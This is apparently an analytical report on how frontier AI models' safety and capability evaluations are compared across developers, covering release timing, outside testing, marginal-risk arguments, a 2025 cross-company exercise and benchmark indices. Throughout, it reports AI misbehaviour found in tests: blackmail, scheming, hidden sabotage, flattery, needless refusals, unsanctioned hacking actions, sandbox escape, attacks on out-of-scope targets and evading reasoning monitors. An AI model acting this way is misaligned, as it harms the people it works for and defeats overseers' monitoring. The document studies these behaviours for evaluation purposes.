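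The company that releases second can compare its model with its rival's new one. Patience (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September included Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier. Webtekno reports in *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* that Google's figures for Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November included GPT-6.2 Sol, released the day before. So it is mainly the first company in a cluster that has to use its rivals' previous models. The second can also choose its tests in light of the results its rival has just published.

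This advantage is smaller for safety tests. When a rival model is a day old, a company can copy its coding score from a launch post or public leaderboard, but it can't run thousands of safety scenarios on the model overnight. That is probably one reason cards mostly compare a model's safety with that of the developer's own older models.

How long does such a table last? By the time of Opus 4.8, Mowshowitz put the gap between Claude releases at about six weeks. If two rivals each release a model every six weeks on average, at random and independent times, the chance that at least one does so within *t* days is

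1 − e^(−*t*/21)

or about 28% within a week and 50% within 15 days. Real releases come in clusters, so a table from the start of a cluster usually ages faster. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, used the past tense within days: Fable 5.1 "was" the most capable public model "at the time of its release".

In an extreme example from February, Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly led Terminal-Bench 2.0 for twenty minutes before GPT-5.3-Codex overtook it. Opus 4.6's score was still as good a measure of the model as before. Similarly, a rival's release can end a model's claim to be the safest on the market without changing whether it is safer than its predecessor or safe enough to use.

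A score can also go out of date when the model behind a name changes. On 7 October, about two weeks after GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna appeared, OpenAI published a new safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for updated versions of both. A September result for "GPT-6 Sol" may therefore not describe the model that customers used in November. Google tends to change the name instead. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon, which was seven weeks old.

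### What a reader could know, and when

Some evidence exists well before the public can read it. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, gave OpenAI its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. SecureBio's public summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), appeared on 2 December, fifteen days after the model's release. The table compares the evidence on that model with the evidence on its September predecessor.

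| Time | GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, released 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | OpenAI warns from 7 August that the model may be Critical in cybersecurity | SecureBio tests the model privately from 26 October |
| Release day | OpenAI's card, with results from AISI and Apollo Research; ARC Prize's two scores | OpenAI's card, with findings from AISI |
| First week | OpenAI adds limitations to its alignment results (9 September) | Mowshowitz publishes a detailed reading of the card (21 November) |
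| First month | OpenAI corrects its medical scores and updates some alignment tests (22 September) | SecureBio publishes its summary (2 December) |
| Three months | OpenAI and SecureBio publish new comparisons between this model and its successor | Not until mid-February 2027 |

On release day, most of the evidence comes from the developer or is relayed by it. The GPT-6 Astra card had sections on tests by AISI and Apollo, but few others could check its claims right away. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI gave the model first to selected business customers and planned to extend it to ChatGPT subscribers and the API in the following days. Public re-runs had to wait for that wider access.

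In an interview after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever". Six days after the launch, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how its honeypot test related to the training. These details matter because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. The clarification gave readers reasons for caution that they hadn't had on launch day, though it didn't refute Altman's claim.

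Waiting a few days also avoids some simple mistakes. In April, one day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of an outside group's findings and removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic relabelled several charts that had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the effort setting reported for Fable's best result on one test from "max" to "high".

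Bigger changes of judgement can take months, as they did with Mythos 5:

- **9 June:** Anthropic reported that an automated audit had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8.
- **July:** Mythos 5 agents took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking challenge.
- **1 September:** Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests.
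- **9 November:** Anthropic published its weakened-sandbox results, with Mythos 5 at 39%.

The June audit and the November test measured different things, so the November result doesn't prove the June one wrong. But anyone who compared Mythos 5 with a rival in June lacked the most worrying evidence about it. The most worrying evidence about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which customers had used for only a few weeks by early December, could also come later.

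### The limits of testing before release

Outside groups that test a model before its release can find problems while the developer still has time to fix them. They often have little time themselves. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests that the American and British AI safety institutes ran before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. It calls their access period "limited" without giving its length, and calls the findings preliminary for that reason. Other periods are better documented:

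| Tester | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | 3 days of testing |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report, the last 7 with updated versions |
| METR | AI research at Anthropic | 78 days, studying the company rather than one model |

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when testers have had longer access to the model. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that takes testers ten days to find on average, and their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do. They would find it in 26% of three-day tests, 50% of seven-day tests and 83% of 18-day tests. If two rival models both have this flaw, and testers get three days with one and 18 with the other, the one tested for three days will probably look safer.

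The model may also change during the test. The version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their software to help the model recover from errors. NIST cautions that a version better suited to tools might still have scored higher, and it makes no claims about other versions.

SecureBio's tests show how much a late change can matter. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in getting past DNA synthesis screening, the checks that stop customers from ordering dangerous genetic material. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, the first version refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after getting access. On 6 November OpenAI supplied new versions, and the one without biology filters refused every request. The versions with full production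 safeguards blocked every request throughout.

An outside group found a weakness and the developer fixed it in time, which is a good argument for testing before release. But a reader who saw only the interim result would have badly underestimated the released model's refusals. And if OpenAI had accidentally weakened the refusals after 13 November, SecureBio's final report would have described a safer model than the one customers got.

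OpenAI's release-day card mentions a similar problem in general terms. In the summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusals after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. It is unclear whether this is the same adjustment. Mowshowitz considers the regressions only partly fixed.

When releases cluster, one tester may have to examine two competing models at the same time. AISI tested both Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The models came out eight days apart, so AISI's work on them may well have overlapped, although the release dates alone don't establish that. METR, which also tested Mythos 5.2, had staff at Anthropic until 29 October.

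Overlapping test periods could reduce the quality of both tests. If a team has time for 600 runs and finds no failures in one model, it can put an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. If it has to split those runs evenly between two models, the limit for each rises to about 1%. Confidentiality could also prevent the team from saying publicly which model did better until both are released. But a team that runs the same test on both models in the same month can compare them much more fairly than the companies can.

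Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption stops being true. They also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. These measures would help with model updates, but many outside testers couldn't enforce them today because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

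### The marginal-risk argument

Close release dates also make it easier to argue that a new model adds little danger because an equally capable one is already available. The argument needs five premises:

1. The existing model is at least as useful for causing harm as the new one.
2. The people who would misuse the new model can already use the existing one.
3. The existing model will stay available.
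4. A second model gives those people no important extra chances.
5. The danger comes from misuse, not from the new model's own behaviour.

Showing that two models are equally capable is hard in a release week, because similar scores may only mean that the test was small or saturated. The new model may also be cheaper or faster, which matters to a criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets.

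Whether a model is available depends on the user. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams about two weeks before it put models with comparable capabilities on open sale. Ordinary criminals could not use the restricted model during those two weeks, so its existence couldn't have justified the wider release. PYMNTS concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That is a sensible assumption for a bank, but how accurate it is depends on how well OpenAI's filters work.

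An existing model can also become unavailable. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after their release, following a US export-control directive. A company that had relied on their availability to justify its own release would have lost that justification within days.

The premise about extra chances fails more often than it may seem, because an attacker needs only one product's safeguards to fail. Suppose each of two equally capable products fails against 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, the share of attackers who succeed with at least one product is

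1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

so the second release nearly doubles the danger even though it adds no new capability. If exactly the same attackers get past both products, the share stays at 10%. The true figure probably lies in between, since some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

Finally, a model can cause harm while working for an honest user. If customers just switch from the old model to the new one, total harm could rise or fall, depending on which model behaves better. If the new model brings in additional use, its accidents add to those of the old one.

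The argument is strongest when the existing model has open weights, meaning anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall such a model, and attackers who already have it gain little from a second model with filters, so refusing to release the second model would do little to prevent misuse. The argument is much weaker for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because their developers control access to both and can change the safeguards or withdraw the models.

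### Where a rival's release can change a developer's duties

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

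The announcement requirement is valuable because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI has used the exception. The other conditions are harder to check because outsiders would have to compare two companies' safeguards. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't appear to have used the exception for that model.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't affect whether a model is High. A rival's release could matter under Google's Critical levels for misuse, which refer to "additional expected harm". If Google counts rival models as part of the existing risk, the same Gemini model adds less harm after a rival's release than before it.

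Anthropic made a similar comparison between two of its own models when it assessed Opus 4.8. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic repeatedly noted in the model's card that Claude Mythos Preview was more capable. It wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 and skipped some of the manual tests for weapons-related risks. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion that Opus 4.8 added little to those risks "in a world that will soon also have Mythos", but he would have preferred that Anthropic run the tests anyway, to keep in practice.

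Anthropic could be read as relying on two different ideas. One is that if Mythos Preview was safe enough, a weaker model with similar safeguards should be too. This doesn't require anybody outside Anthropic to have access to Mythos Preview. The other is that Opus 4.8 adds little because people can get something better. That doesn't work if the better model isn't on general sale yet, even if it will be soon.

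A company could withhold a model because it's too dangerous, then cite that model as a reason to take fewer precautions with the next one. Mowshowitz calls this danger "double counting". He considers it a pattern to watch for, but he doesn't think Anthropic did it with Opus 4.8, because in his view the company had judged Mythos Preview acceptable except in cybersecurity.

If rival developers each compare their new model only with the most dangerous one already available, small increases in danger add up across companies, just as they can within one company's line of models. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, prevents this because it stays the same when a rival releases a model. But it is of little use for the narrower question of whether withholding one particular model would help.

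### Whether rivals' dates shorten testing

The public evidence shows rivalry between AI companies and some short tests, but it doesn't show that any company cut its tests short because a competitor was about to launch.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This gives OpenAI a possible motive for choosing that week, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI dropped a test to meet that date. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but nothing connects the length of Apollo's access to the Fable launch.

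Some evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI cares about more than beating its rivals to market. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its protections. Bloomberg reports that later in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope.

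The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra also make it unlikely that OpenAI rushed the model out in response to Fable 5.2. SecureBio had access two weeks before Anthropic's launch and received the updated versions three days before it. OpenAI could still have shortened the last stage of testing after 9 November.

Better evidence would require developers to publish the planned and actual access dates for each outside tester. If access periods were regularly shorter than planned when a rival had just launched a model, but not at other times, that would support the suspicion that rival launches shorten testing.

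## Results from one tester on several developers' models

Two developers' system cards differ in so many ways that a reader can rarely tell what caused a gap between two scores. An outside group that tests both models can remove most of these differences by giving each model the same tasks, harness, budget and number of attempts, and by using one grader and one rule for counting cheating. AISI did this when it ran Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated networks.

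The same tester can still treat two models unequally. It may know one developer's models better, its tests may target weaknesses first found in one of the two models, or its test harness may work better with one of them.

A single tester may also have unequal access to different developers' models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's evidence from Anthropic included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. If METR had compared those scores with those of OpenAI's public models, Anthropic's lead would have looked too large, however carefully METR ran the tests. Access to the models' chains of thought can also be unequal, as it was when AISI tested three Claude models and GPT-5.

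Some testers state limits on what their comparisons show. When the American and British institutes tested o1 in 2024, they compared it with two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST says the comparisons were meant only to show how much o1's abilities had improved relative to those models.

Unequal treatment is less of a problem when a tester compares successive models from one developer, because those models usually work with the same tools. In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

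### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August, in OpenAI (2025) and in Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also reported results for its own models, so both reports cover the same six models.

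Both companies used the public API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could run its tests. The results therefore reflect the behaviour of the models themselves, including their trained refusals, and ChatGPT or Claude customers might have seen different behaviour.

OpenAI tested whether models obey the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them, resist jailbreaks, make false statements, and scheme. It used "scheming" to mean lying, deliberately underperforming or gaming a goal. Anthropic focused on flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to evade oversight.

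Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 that simulated both the user and the environment. Starting from 250 written prompts, the auditor ran about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation. The transcripts did not identify the model being tested, except in rare cases where its replies included its name.

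| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Following the developer's instructions over the user's | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the rest |
| Jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | OpenAI | Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the companies |
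| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most permissive, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version |
| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded much more often, mostly because the harness held OpenAI's models back |

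Anthropic found none of its own or OpenAI's models "egregiously misaligned", although all of them behaved worryingly in some simulations. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models. That judgment is more persuasive than a company's praise for its own model, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that result.

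The position of o4-mini is less clear. Bowman and colleagues rate it alongside o3 in their summary, but in their account of the automated audit they group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.

Even o3's advantage depended on which tool Anthropic used. When Anthropic tested the same models for similar faults with a second auditor, the models ranked in a different order, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. This auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, chose its own lines of attack and investigated each model 50 times.

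### Why neither company called the comparison exact

OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Anthropic said it wasn't prioritising precise quantitative comparisons. The main reason both gave was that each had better access to its own models and more experience with them.

**OpenAI built several tests around its own models' weaknesses.** For the test of conflicting instructions, people searched for conversations that made particular models fail, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the other models. This method can make equally robust models look different. If two models each fail on 5% of attacks, testers who try 1,000 attacks on Model A will find about 50 that work. When they use those 50 as the test, Model A fails on all of them, while Model B fails on only about 5% if its weaknesses are unrelated to A's. Real tests are less extreme because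 models share many weaknesses, but Claude's slight lead over o3 on this test is still poor evidence that Claude was better. OpenAI said it had expected its own models to be at a disadvantage.

OpenAI had also developed nearly all of the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. It ran each of the 13 scenarios 100 times. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the others would have an average scheming rate of 7.7%, so a single scenario can decide a ranking. OpenAI therefore also reported how many scenarios produced no scheming and how many had scheming rates below 5% and below 50%.

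**Anthropic's harness suited Claude.** In most of Anthropic's tests, the models had to write tool commands as ordinary text, in a format Anthropic had designed for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping before they did. If such errors occurred at random and always prevented misconduct, they would lower a true misconduct rate of 10% only to 9.4%. The effect is probably larger in long tasks with many commands.

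The sabotage test used each company's tool mechanism, but it didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. This may have hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini most, since they reason at every turn. A model that can't finish a complicated task can't secretly sabotage it, so OpenAI's models may have looked safer because the harness made them less capable.

**OpenAI and Anthropic ran Claude in different modes.** OpenAI usually left reasoning on, while Anthropic turned it off for its automated audit, so "Claude Opus 4" results in the two reports don't describe quite the same system. This setting mattered in OpenAI's scheming test, where Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

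**One grader wasn't equally accurate for every model.** OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each rewritten in about 20 ways. Staff who read the apparent failures found that the automatic grader often scored a tactful redirection as compliance. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to follow fair housing law.

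Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of harmful requests. The first refuses the rest bluntly, while the second redirects the user. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of blunt refusals and 5% of redirections, it will report failure rates of about 6% for the first model and nearly 10% for the second.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have solved this. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even as it deceived. A monitor that searches for such words would catch o3 more easily than Opus 4. This remains a problem. According to OpenAI's summary on thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

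Testing every model the same way can also hide a real protection that only some of them offer. In another test, OpenAI told the models to act as mathematics tutors and not give away answers, then had simulated students try to extract them. Putting these rules in the developer message that OpenAI's API provides raised o3's score above 98% and GPT-4.1's above 75%. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left those scores out of the main comparison. This was fair to Claude but understated the protection available to OpenAI's customers. A tester can address both concerns by publishing both results, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its two harnesses.

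### Fewer false statements through more refusals

OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or declined. The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions. On questions about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements; o3 made more, but it also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers.

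On a set of short questions called SimpleQA, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Claude made fewer false statements there mainly because it attempted fewer questions. If a model declines a share *d* of questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, its rate of false statements is

false statements = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a*)

A model can lower this rate by knowing more or by answering less. OpenAI's figures for questions about music and entertainment show how misleading it can be by itself. The last two columns come from the formula and its counterpart for correct answers:

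| Model | Declined | Correct when it answered | Correct, of all questions | False, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 62% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

Sonnet 4 made fewer false statements than Opus 4, although three-quarters of its answers were wrong, compared with half of Opus 4's.

Sonnet 4 is not the best choice for these questions, however heavily false answers are penalized. If each correct answer earns one point and each false answer loses *c* points, then over 100 questions Opus 4 scores 19 − 19*c* and Sonnet 4 scores about 5 − 14*c*. Sonnet 4 scores higher than Opus 4 only if *c* is above about 3, and at that penalty a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

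The same applies to harmful requests, because a model can refuse all of them by refusing everything. A refusal rate is much more informative when reported with the rate of needless refusals, such as the 4% that Anthropic found for o3.

These figures are weak evidence of how the models perform in everyday use. When OpenAI let the models search the web, they all did extremely well on the questions about people.

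### What has followed the exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic already had strained relations when they published their evaluations of each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month because OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

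Bowman and colleagues expected such coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They preferred to release test materials that anyone could run, including the sabotage test and the blackmail scenarios.

Outside testers have since run the same tests on both companies' models, as AISI did in the study by Souly and colleagues. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company's risk of losing control of its models, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The plan goes further than the 2025 exercise because it covers how a company uses its models as well as how they behave in tests.

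### METR's update of November 2026

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known results from one tester on many developers' models. By early 2026, they had become too imprecise to rank the leading models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its test suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 6 hours for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes the estimate for GPT-5.2. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

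*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evidence from METR's tests of public models on skills that could speed up AI research. According to its full title, these skills are also "getting harder to measure". Testing public models avoids some of the unequal access that comes with work inside a company, though public access usually doesn't include a model's raw reasoning.

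METR kept its basic method of rating each task by how long it takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

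In one judgement task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

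The test-design task gives useful evidence about how far models are from matching researchers, but it can't rank developers. If every model's designs are useless, they all get the same score, even if one model came much closer than another. This is the reverse of saturation, and easier tasks of the same kind or a finer grading scale would fix it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

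Kinniment and colleagues also included robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. These checks matter for comparing developers because a time horizon can depend heavily on a few long tasks or on how the tester counts cheating, as METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Results from real work also suggest caution. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time was therefore probably below four hours on OpenAI's own work, far less than the 11.3 hours METR estimated for Sol using its standard rule. The two measurements use different models, tasks and definitions of success, so neither refutes the other.

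Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail. His argument therefore works better as a criticism of time horizons in general than of any ranking between Anthropic and its rivals.

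OpenAI's figures also show how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They would score 68% on a suite with four monitoring tasks for every coding task, and 36% if that ratio were reversed. A tester that evaluates every model can give them all the same mixture of tasks, but that mixture can still favour a developer whose model is strong in the most common kind.

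### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more practical test by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

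Epoch then tested the November models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six include the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

This kind of result is useful because the standard comes from the work itself and doesn't change when a rival releases a better model. But two models that both fall short of the standard may differ greatly in ability, so the result doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra does the work better.

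The October tie at 65% doesn't show that those two models were equally good either. If scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each average would be about 6 points. Even if pairing the scores by task halved the variance of the difference, a comparison on 11 tasks could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. More tasks would help, but Hong and colleagues say this kind of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

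Epoch's staff were also judging whether a machine could do their own jobs, which might have made them strict. That would affect the verdict on all six models more than their ranking.

The test measures usefulness rather than safety, but it has some bearing on the risk levels for AI research. Anthropic's higher threshold includes a model that could replace its whole research staff, and a model that can't do Epoch's routine work to an employee's standard probably can't do that. The evidence is limited because drafting articles and designing graphics differ a good deal from training AI models, and a model could speed up research considerably without replacing anyone.

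### Whether every developer should run the others' tests

A more ambitious version of the 2025 exercise would have every developer run every other developer's safety tests on each new model. Readers could then compare two cards from the same week on many of the same tests.

The arrangement would also find more faults. If each of four companies' test suites finds half of a model's serious faults, a developer using only its own suite would miss the other half. With all four, it would miss about 6% if the suites missed faults independently of each other, and more if they tended to miss the same ones. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered some areas OpenAI hadn't prioritised, such as whistleblowing. The models don't have to be tested under identical conditions for this benefit, because a serious fault is worth fixing even if nobody can tell whether a rival's model has it more often.

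If four companies each released a model every six weeks and ran the other three companies' suites on every release, they would run about 100 outside suites a year between them. Running one shared suite on every model would take about 35 runs. OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly straightforward to run and thought standard software would make them easier, while Anthropic stressed the logistics and the difficulty of working with unfamiliar models. A small common core of tests would take much less work than exchanging full suites, but it would miss more faults.

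Companies have more reason to keep some tests secret than others. Sharing questions about flattery poses little danger, but questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. Methods for catching a deceptive model also become less useful if they leak into future models' training data.

A developer that has a rival's test can train its model to pass it. The model may then do well on those questions without becoming safer in general. This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith, because a company that sees a poor result will try to fix the behaviour, and its model may learn the test's particular scenarios in the process. Developers can already do this with their own tests, so results on a rival's test might still be more trustworthy than the ones they publish now.

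One remedy is to keep part of each test secret. Suppose a company splits 1,000 questions at random, giving 500 to a rival and the rest to an outside group that keeps them secret. If the rival's model gives harmful answers to 3% of the shared questions and 6% of the secret ones, the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error. That would be fairly good evidence that the model had learned the shared questions.

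Much therefore depends on who holds the questions and who runs the test:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers run rivals' tests on their own models | Possible before release, with full access to the model | The developer sees the questions and reports its own results |
| Developers run their own tests on rivals' models, as in 2025 | The questions stay secret | Hard to do before release, and the tester is a competitor |
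| An outside group runs tests from every developer | No competitor handles the model or the questions | Depends on the group's capacity and on equal access |

An outside group is the best choice for ranking models, and OpenAI saw particular value in independent institutes for this work. Developers gain more from running a rival's tests themselves when they want to find faults, because they can do so early enough to change the model. Developers could do both by sharing tests that pose little danger with each other and giving the rest to an outside group.

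Limited testing capacity is the main obstacle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all, because METR can't test every model. Access is less of an obstacle than it was, since AISI tested both companies' November models before release. To produce a common result, AISI would have needed to run the same tests on comparable versions of the models and get both companies' permission to publish the scores together.

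## Scores that combine many tests

Two developers' cards seldom share more than a few tests, and outside testers can't run every test on every model. One way to compare the models despite these gaps is to combine many test results into a single number for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this even for models that were given different tests.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch borrowed its approach from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and each model has a capability *C*. A model's expected score on a test is the logistic function of *s*(*C* − *D*):

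expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise or fall on either side of that point. Epoch illustrates this with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
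| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models very well when their ability is close to the test's difficulty, but it hardly separates models far above or below that level. WeirdML separates models less sharply but works over a wider range of ability.

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from all the scores it has collected. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

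### Two models with one test in common

Suppose Model A takes tests X and Y, and Model B takes tests Y and Z. No other model has taken any of them, and all three have a slope of 0.1. On Y, the only shared test, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *s*

so A is 4.1 points above Y's difficulty and B is exactly level with it. A therefore leads by 4.1 points.

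A also scored 80% on X, and B scored 30% on Z, but these results don't help to compare the models. A's 80% could mean that A is strong or that X is easy, and without other models' scores on X there is no way to tell. The ranking rests entirely on Y:

| What changes | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 points |
| B scores 65% on Y, thanks to a better harness | −2.1 points |
| Y's slope is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 2.0 points |

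Results from other models make the comparison much more reliable. Suppose many models have taken all three tests, and their scores put the difficulties of X, Y and Z at 145, 150 and 160. A's two results then imply capabilities of 158.9 and 154.1, and B's imply 150.0 and 151.5. Averaging each model's two values puts A ahead by 5.7 points. If B's better harness raised its score on Y to 65%, A would still lead by 2.6 points.

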